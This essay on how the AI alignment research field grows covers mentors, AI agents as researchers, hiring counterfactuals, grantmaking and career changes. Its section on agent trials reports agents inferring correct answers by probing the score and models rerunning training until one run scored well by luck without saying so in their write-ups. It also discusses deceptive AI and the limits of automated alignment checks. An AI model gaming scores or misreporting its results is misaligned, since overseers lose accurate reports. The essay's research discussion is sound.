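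Some researchers think this has already happened. In the discussion under *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, said that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, had probably been "pretty bad" for AI safety overall, given what the people who worked on it could have done instead. Interpretability is the largest category in the conference count, so if he is right, the field misdirected a good part of its growth. Braun has almost the opposite complaint, that the typical safety researcher should choose much more ambitious problems and that jobs and funding discourage this.

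Such disagreement is a better reason to try a variety of approaches than to keep the field small. If ten approaches each have an independent 10% chance of success, a field that pursues all ten has a 65% chance that at least one will work, compared with 10% if it pursues only one. Research results can also bring agreement, as they did in quantum computing, where researchers produced those results while the field was still small and divided.

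Newcomers go where there are mentors and jobs, so they don't spread evenly across research approaches. If half of all mentors work on one approach, about half of the next generation will probably start there too. A funder who wants growth to increase the variety of approaches has to pay for mentors and posts in the less popular ones before the newcomers arrive.

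## AI agents as additional researchers

Mentors limit how fast a field can grow because people take years to train. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks such as writing code and running experiments, needs no such training. Once one agent can do a piece of research, a laboratory can start a hundred copies the same day. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. For a field with perhaps a thousand people, agents could be a sudden and very large addition to the workforce. But adding copies doesn't add computing power, the copies may all try similar ideas, and someone has to check what they produce.

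### Alignment problems with a score

Agents have done best on problems where a computer can score each attempt. At Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents to train a strong model using only the unreliable answers of a weaker one. Researchers study this problem because people may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was

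performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. If the teacher is at 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem, built the datasets and given each agent a different starting direction. They also had to look for cheating. Some agents worked out which answers were correct by changing one at a time and watching the score, a trick none of the researchers had predicted.

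The results only partly carried over to new settings. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another method failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

Chen and colleagues' later trial had better results. Teams of five agents tried to correct ten common failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people measure its success. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

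Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human idea for each failure, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, excluding the computing for their experiments, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

However, the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison of people and agents, but as support for a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people then refine those methods.

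They also had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that agents can help align models at least as capable as themselves, but the comparison covers only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix.

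### Inventing methods and answering open questions

Agents have had less success when they needed an original idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, try to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

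Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck, and neither made this clear in its write-up. Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did better but still didn't match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus processor time. The researchers who had written the submissions then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

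The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' judgement was much weaker. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

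Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own solutions. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, that model failed in nearly all the same ways.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in these trials. METR measures progress by how long a human would need to do the tasks that models can complete. In METR's original data, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

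Models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests of AI models useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and no model met the standard the group expects of its employees.

Agents can speed up research a great deal without completing projects alone. If coding and experiments take half of a project's time and agents reduce that half to almost nothing, the project takes about half as long. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its main estimate, which is that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to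 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration.

METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check this conclusion.

### What many copies are worth

The growth equation can treat agents as additional research input. If one agent does a fraction a of a researcher's work, the output of N researchers and M agents is

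Y = (N + aM)^λ

Adding 1,800 agents that each do half as much as a person to a field of 100 researchers raises output as much as having ten times as many people would. The formula assumes that agents can do every part of the work. If they can't, the parts that only people can do will eventually delay the rest.

Making researchers faster has a different effect from adding more of them, because λ describes what is lost when many researchers work at the same time. A team that works ten times as fast does ten years of work in one, whatever the value of λ. Faster agents could therefore shorten work that has to be done in sequence, which adding people can't do, but an experiment that needs a week of computing would still take a week.

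Copies of the same model may have a lower λ than people because they tend to have the same ideas. Suppose a problem has K equally promising approaches and each of n researchers picks one at random. On average they will try

K × [1 − (1 − 1/K)^n]

different approaches. The table compares people who consider all 50 approaches to a problem with agents that consider only the same ten.

| Number of researchers or agents | 10 | 50 | 100 |
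|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing among 50 approaches | 9.1 | 31.8 | 43.4 |
| Agents choosing among the same 10 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Agents assigned different approaches | 10 | 50 | 50 |

Wen and colleagues found that agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches and progressed more slowly than agents with assigned directions. In Chen and colleagues' trial, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique, but assigning the agents different directions did not improve results. Duplication probably matters more when nobody knows which approach will work than when the literature already contains a good one, which additional agents can refine.

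Agents could also have a higher λ than people because they can share results immediately. A human researcher may wait months for a colleague's paper and never hear about the experiments that failed. Chen and colleagues' agents posted every result, with its code, on a shared forum. In the sycophancy trial, the best score was 23.3% with the forum and 17.1% without it, although each figure comes from a single run.

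Even with sharing, computing power limits how many projects agents can complete. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of methods because each needed only about 30 minutes on one processor. If each project needs 3,000 processor-hours, as in Epoch's test, a laboratory with 30,000 processor-hours a month can complete ten projects a month, whether it has ten agents or a thousand. Extra agents can help choose better experiments but can't increase the number the laboratory runs.

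### Checking the work

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, puts the validation of AI-generated ideas first among the questions facing science funders. When agents can write papers easily, the time experts have available to check them may determine how much a field learns.

Suppose one in 20 papers written by AI agents is good, and an expert needs two days to check a paper. In 200 working days, the expert can check 100 papers and will find about five good ones, however many more the agents write. If an AI reviewer first screens the papers and passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, about a third of the papers it passes will be good, so the expert will find about 32 a year. While expert time limits how many papers get checked, better screening will add far more good papers than additional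 agents will.

We don't know whether AI reviewers are that accurate. In Kirgis and colleagues' trial, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft. Both final papers deserved rejection, so these rejections don't show whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

Checking a method is easier when it is simple and can be scored reliably. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expect this to change if agents start producing ideas that people can't easily follow.

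### Why alignment is harder to hand over

If an agent claims to have made a model better at mathematics, developers can test the model. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the most important alignment questions have no such test. Researchers can't safely give a very capable AI the opportunity to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would. They have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how strong that evidence is.

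Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps establish that the next is safe. The plan draws on earlier proposals, including one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2025. Bowkis and colleagues think it could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a file a name from which the model can tell that it is being tested.

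The agents' errors are also likely to be correlated because they share the same training. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, and that assumption would make them miss the model, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Adding a thousand more tests based on that assumption wouldn't bring the chance below 5%.

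More optimistic researchers reply that much alignment work can already be measured. Wen and colleagues, who include the alignment researcher Jan Leike, want agents to take over well-specified problems so that people have more time for the vague ones. They question whether agents need research taste, since many varied attempts might work just as well. They also argue that a general solution to the weak-to-strong problem would let people train agents to do work that nobody can score.

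The case for giving agents measurable problems is strong, and Chen and colleagues' results support it. There is much less support for extending this to work without a score, because Wen and colleagues measured success against correct answers they already had, and nobody has such answers in the cases that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Refusing to use agents wouldn't eliminate unnoticed errors, since human researchers make them too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. But if agents speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because capabilities results are easier to measure, there will be less time to find those errors.

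### What a junior or senior researcher adds

Suppose a project takes 20 hours of choosing, designing and interpreting experiments and 80 hours of coding and running them. A senior researcher who delegates the coding and running to agents can direct five projects in the time one used to take. If checking the agents' work takes another 20 hours per project, the number falls to 2.5, which is still a large gain. A junior researcher whom a laboratory would have hired only to code and run experiments now has to compete with agents that cost a few dollars an hour.

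Senior judgement is valuable only where it is better than the agents' own. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this on measurable problems. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. The human researchers averaged 2.5 years in the field, and the most experienced researchers might have offered better ideas. But senior people probably add more by deciding what to measure and recognising when evidence doesn't support a conclusion, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial did badly.

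Junior researchers can do some of this work, such as building tests or looking for errors in agents' results. The work requires judgement that many of them are still developing, and engineering has been one way to gain it. If laboratories stop hiring beginners for engineering, fewer people may become mentors, which would slow the field's growth. A laboratory that wants more senior researchers later may therefore have to pay for junior posts now, even when agents could do the work more cheaply.

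## Where one more person helps alignment research most

A laboratory hiring a junior researcher usually has other candidates, and would hire one of them if its first choice went elsewhere. A researcher can therefore add much less than the work they do in the job. Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers, gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If that surgeon had never applied, someone else would probably have taken the job and saved many of the same patients.

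### Who would have done the job otherwise?

Let H be the output of the new employee, S the output of the employer's second choice, and e the chance that the post would otherwise have stayed empty. On average, the new employee adds

H − (1 − e) × S

If e is 0, they add only the difference between the two candidates. If e is 1, they add everything they produce.

Some employers have estimated both quantities. The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* surveyed leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. On average, they valued hiring their first choice instead of their second at $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. They valued filling the post at all at $272,222 for a junior post and $1,450,000 for a senior one. At both levels, getting the first choice was worth about a third as much to them as filling the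 post.

These figures are rough. Judging by the survey's funding totals, only 11 organisations answered that part, and not all of them worked on AI. Leaders also have a reason to call their staff hard to replace. Someone who helped build the survey has quoted the junior figure as $50,737, which would reduce the fraction from a third to less than a fifth.

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out that an employer's second choice can take another job and do it better than whoever would have had it. Suppose four candidates could produce 10, 9, 8 and 7 units a year, and the field has three posts. Without the best candidate, the other three produce 24 units. With the best candidate, the top three produce 27 and the fourth leaves, so the field gains 3 units, although the employer who hires the best candidate instead of the second-best gains only 1. If the field had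 a fourth post that would otherwise stay empty, it would gain all 10. The value of one more person therefore depends on whether the field is short of posts or short of people who can fill them.

### A junior researcher, a mentor and a research manager

One unit is what a competent junior researcher produces in a year. Suppose a mentor does one unit of research and also helps each of four beginners produce half a unit more than they would alone. A research manager helps researchers plan projects and solve practical problems but does not direct the science. Suppose one manager makes 15 researchers 10% more productive. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

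| Post | Output of new employee | Output of second choice | Chance the post would stay empty | Added output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | 1.0 | 0.85 | 10% | 0.24 |
| Mentor | 3.0 | 2.4 | 60% | 2.04 |
| Research manager | 1.5 | 1.2 | 50% | 0.90 |

The mentor produces three times as much as the junior researcher but adds nearly nine times as much, because the employer would struggle to find another mentor. If employers could always hire their second choice, the mentor would add 0.6, the manager 0.3 and the junior researcher 0.15. The manager's value also depends on how much they raise the productivity of the 15 researchers, which is hard to measure. If the increase were only 2%, and the second choice were again four fifths as good, the manager would add 0.18 under the original hiring assumptions, less than the junior researcher adds under the same assumptions.

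The table assumes that each new employee comes from outside the field, but most mentors already work in it. If the mentor would otherwise have produced 1.5 units for another organisation that can't replace them, the field gains about 0.5 units instead of 2. The table also covers only one year. A junior researcher who becomes a mentor three years later adds far more over a career, which is the best reason to hire one.

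### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Their answers support the assumption that mentors are hard to replace. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so an organisation may be unable to take on more staff even when it has the money. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision. They rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust. A few large organisations had enough supervisors but could not hire because of internal limits on staff numbers.

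MATS sorts people into three types. "Iterators" run experiments within an existing research agenda, "Connectors" create new agendas, and "Amplifiers" manage projects and support other people's research. Technical employers mostly wanted Iterators, but most of those interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the execution.

Interviewees also said that experienced engineers gained more from AI tools than junior ones. Experienced engineers noticed and fixed badly designed AI-generated code, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. This fits the trials, where AI agents did much better at engineering than at judgement.

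Greater demand for Connectors may not mean many jobs for them. John Teichman, who did the interviews, said that most organisations have one founder with a new agenda, and everyone else iterates on it. If an organisation of 20 has one such post, doubling the number of Connectors would help only if many of them started organisations or led small groups in which AI agents did the work of junior staff.

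MATS describes the results as a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study. It chose the organisations itself, spoke to fewer people in governance, and has an interest in the answers because it trains candidates for these employers. It also hadn't formally checked how accurate the forecasts in its similar 2024 report were. The shortage of supervisors is the most credible finding, because it agrees with the programme's own records and with METR's difficulty in hiring. The forecast about Connectors is much less certain.

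### Founders

Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in a 2025 essay that the field gives founders too little status and support compared with researchers. His case is stronger because founders are harder to replace. Somebody else usually takes a job that a researcher turns down at an established laboratory, but an organisation and all its posts may never exist if its would-be founder does something else. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, concluded in 2023 that AI systems which only pretend to share their developers' aims were the biggest problem, and that nobody was designing tests for them. He started Apollo Research, which now employs other people to design those tests.

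Several people who replied to Kidd agreed that the field needed founders but objected to encouraging beginners:

- Founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing, with no mentor to ask and often no clear sign when they are wrong. One critic struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced founder.
- A fifth company that tests models, or a fourth interpretability laboratory, adds little. Another critic thought founders were valuable only where everybody else had neglected a problem.
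- New organisations tend to drift towards problems that are easier, or that funders and AI companies like. In an ordinary business, customers eventually stop paying for something useless, but a safety nonprofit can keep its funding for years without helping.

The first two objections narrow Kidd's argument but don't defeat it. They suggest that an experienced researcher with a neglected idea should consider founding an organisation, and that a recent graduate should usually work for somebody else first. Drift is harder to guard against, because the people who judge new organisations may share the founders' mistakes.

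### Generalists

Organisations also need generalists to run programmes, manage staff and organise events, and these people may be harder to find than researchers. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the policy institute IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of a fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. The same article quotes an estimate that fellowships for non-research work will train only about 300 people in 2026, compared with about 2,000 in research fellowships.

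The fellowship figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Kairos and Constellation made the estimate when they were launching a residency for generalists. They also estimated that a few hundred people work in non-research jobs, compared with a few thousand researchers, so the number of trainees per existing job may be similar in the two groups.

The shortage also depends on what employers require. Kairos and Constellation say that a non-research post can attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer have the necessary competence, commitment and knowledge of AI safety. Employers could find more candidates if they stopped requiring knowledge of AI safety, but someone without it may not recognise which project matters. One person who hires for a technical team said he would rather teach a researcher to manage than try to teach a professional manager the technical background. If other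 employers do the same, they will fill management posts by taking people out of research, and the field will gain less than it appears to.

The *Survey of AI safety leaders* (2026) goes further and suggests that other areas need additional resources more than technical research does. Before a summit in early 2026, 58 people who work on catastrophic risks each chose up to three areas that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy, policy, pressure on companies and relations between China and the United States ranked highest.

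Readers objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from one circle, which one reader thought represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject. The question was also about where resources should go, not where a particular person would contribute most. A gifted experimenter who hates meetings may still add more as a researcher, even if the respondents are right about the field's priorities.

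### Grantmakers

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, which employs grantmakers, writes that when a strong candidate turns down a grantmaking job, the organisation often ends up with one fewer grantmaker instead of hiring someone else. He expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year.

Muehlhauser says that without the grantmaker, the $30 million would usually sit in an account for another year, so the grantmaker's contribution is to get it spent sooner. If a dollar spent this year does 20% more good than a dollar spent next year, bringing forward $30 million is worth about as much as an additional $6 million next year, which is still a great deal for one employee.

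One critic, who sometimes makes grants for another funder, questioned whether the shortage was real. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million immediately. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation may want money from other funders, may need more money than his team thinks the next project is worth, or may be waiting for someone to review its plans. He also said that the new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and on finding founders for projects that don't yet exist, which takes far longer than approving an application.

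Another reader calculated that the field had only about 28 workers for each grantmaker, which seemed too few to keep a grantmaker busy. A member of Muehlhauser's team answered that this count was too low, and that the relevant number is how many people could work in the field if funded. This is a fair reply, but nobody knows how many such people there are, so the shortage is hard to verify. A funder could also spend faster by investigating each grant less thoroughly. The case for another grantmaker is therefore strongest when that person can find good projects that would not otherwise have applied for funding.

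### Helping other people enter the field

Capacity-building means recruiting and training people, or providing the programmes and workplaces they need. Asya Bergal, who funds it at Coefficient Giving, argues that if you persuade one equally talented friend to spend a career on alignment, you almost double what you would have achieved alone, as long as persuading them takes little of your own time. She thinks many recent recruits to organisations such as Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could have done more by starting or joining a capacity-building project.

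Her evidence includes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents answered an open-ended question about the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team funded.

However, someone who was already determined to work on AI safety would probably have joined the university group, and might name it as an influence even if it didn't change their career. The survey also missed people who attended the same groups and then lost interest. Bergal acknowledges that she has no rigorous way to compare capacity-building with research. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood agreed that anyone able to lead such a project should strongly consider it, but didn't know how many of the people she had in mind could.

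The value of a course depends on how many careers it changes. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact, a team of seven, has taught more than 7,000 people about AI safety and that nearly 1,000 of them now work in the field full time. If the courses brought a tenth of those 1,000 into the field, BlueDot is responsible for about 100 careers. But if each newcomer took a post from someone two thirds as good, the gain is equivalent to only about 33 careers. If the courses also brought in only one in a hundred, the gain falls to about three careers, fewer than BlueDot's staff. The figure of 1,000 is surprising because the 2025 headcount for the whole field was only about 1,100. Either 80,000 Hours counts a wider range of jobs or the headcount is much too low.

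Recruiters also can't control what people do next. Someone who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled the participant whose plans had changed most obviously. This person had shown little interest in AI safety, decided during their conversations to work on it, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. But while a brief conversation can redirect a forty-year career, it is too short for the recruiter to learn much about the person or the likely result.

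This makes longer programmes safer than brief persuasion, although they reach fewer people. It also makes capacity-building a better choice for someone who understands the research well enough to notice when a recruit is choosing the wrong problem.

### Governments and nonprofits, or AI companies?

AI companies offer high pay, large amounts of computing power and access to the newest models, so they can usually find another good candidate. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* suggests that a machine learning expert willing to work for a government or a small charity will probably find a post that might otherwise stay empty.

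Suppose a senior researcher would produce 1.5 units of research a year at a company, which could otherwise hire someone who produces 1.3. The same researcher would produce only 0.8 at a government institute, because it has fewer computers and more paperwork. The institute would otherwise have a 50% chance of finding someone else, who would produce 0.6. The researcher therefore adds 0.2 units at the company and an expected 0.5 at the institute, despite producing little more than half as much there.

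The argument is weaker for work that only companies can do. MATS Research reports that building a safety method into a commercial model means reducing harmful behaviour without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and that nobody outside a company can study this properly. Companies mostly fill these posts with their own engineers, so an outsider who can do the job may be easy to replace unless those engineers know little about safety.

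Governments also need more than technical skill. According to the interviews, the main gap in governance was direct experience of how agencies and legislatures work, which people can't get from reading alone. An alignment researcher who joins a ministry may spend the first year learning what a civil servant already knows. A post may also be empty because the job is bad, and someone who takes it and leaves exhausted after six months may have added nothing.

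### Does experience carry over from other fields?

People with long careers in other fields could supply the senior staff that alignment research lacks without being trained from scratch. But research on scientists who change fields suggests that they may lose much of their advantage when they move.

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measured how far millions of papers were from their authors' earlier work, and did the same for patents. For each paper, it compared the journals cited with those the author had cited before. About 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The gap appeared across fields and career stages, and it had grown over five decades.

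Scientists may change subject because their old work is going badly, which would make changing look more harmful than it is. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test, because it gave scientists in every field a sudden reason to change subject that was unrelated to how their work was going. Many moved far from their earlier subjects to study it, and the further they moved, the less impact their COVID-19 papers tended to have.

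An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the paper explored the benefits of changing subject too little (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The reviewer also suggested that the rewards of changing subject might come later, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that fields would measure distance better than journals.

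Changing subject early in a career seems to do less harm. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications for doctoral places at one American university, 38.5% of them from people whose last degree was in another subject. The average applicant who changed subject was 0.8 percentage points less likely to get a place, against an overall acceptance rate of 15%. Those who enrolled finished more slowly, with a graduation rate about 11% lower at any given time, but they published about as much as other students and drew about as many citations. They were also no more likely to be among the most successful, which suggests that changing subject is not a gamble with occasional large rewards.

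The penalty in *Nature* is probably too high for machine learning researchers who move to alignment, because they keep the same tools and read many of the same papers. A biologist or an economist makes a much longer move. The figures also count citations, which don't show whether the new subject matters more than the old one. If only hits counted, a researcher making the longest move would do as much good as before when a hit in the new field was worth about 3.4 times as much as one in the old field. A person who thinks alignment is far more important than their present subject could accept a large penalty and still do more good. For an employer, an experienced newcomer who has lost half their advantage may still be better than a beginner.

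### How 670 people can apply for a post that stays empty

In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 professionals trying to move into AI safety and to seven people who led organisations or handled recruitment. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, government and health care. One organisation had received 670 applications for one special-projects post. Yet interviewees described posts that stayed empty for months, and some employers preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk a bad hire.

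Most of the professionals had come forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so people with bad experiences were probably overrepresented. But both facts can be true without anyone lying or being incompetent.

Suppose 20 of the 670 applicants could do the job well. A first screen that passes 80% of them and 10% of the others leaves 81 people, 16 of whom are good candidates. At five minutes per application, this screen takes about 56 hours. If the employer then trusts only recommendations from people it knows, and just two of the 16 have one, only those two remain. If both take better offers, the post stays empty, even though at least 14 other applicants could have done the job and still wanted it.

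Interviewees described applicants who used AI to write CVs that matched the advertisement perfectly but couldn't discuss the experience listed on them. Some candidates with impressive CVs did badly in trials, while a less obvious candidate did well. Three organisations found it hard to judge qualifications from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described questions about which events or programmes a candidate had attended. The answers tell an employer more about the candidate's social circle than about their ability.

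Caution can also be rational when supervisors are scarce. Suppose a good hire adds 1 unit and a bad one subtracts 2, because senior staff spend months correcting the work. An organisation would then lose 0.2 units on average by hiring a candidate with a 60% chance of being good, so it does better to wait. If a four-week trial reduced the loss from a bad hire to 0.5, the same candidate would add 0.4 units on average. Some employers who spoke to MATS Research wanted trials of this length and thought they could screen four to five times as many people that way. However, a month's trial is difficult for people who have a job or children, or who lack a visa, and many experienced people are in one of these situations.

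A recommendation takes the candidate less effort. Xiang and colleagues estimate that a letter from someone who publishes in the new subject removed about three quarters of the disadvantage in doctoral admissions, though on their main measure this result could be due to chance. In alignment research, a senior newcomer could get such a recommendation by doing a short project with an established researcher. But that project also takes a mentor's time, so experienced newcomers only partly avoid the field's main shortage.

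Many attempts to change career will fail until employers get better at recognising outsiders. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* argues that trying can still be rational for someone who greatly values having a direct impact. Suppose an attempt means giving up half a year of useful work elsewhere, and has a 10% chance of leading to a job in which the person would do ten years' worth of such work. The expected gain is one year of work, twice what the person gave up. But if the employer would otherwise have hired someone two thirds as good, the expected gain to the field is only a third of a year, less than the half year given up. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, the attempt would be worthwhile for the field too. Applicants can't tell which case they are in, because nobody publishes how often such attempts succeed or how good the unsuccessful candidates were.
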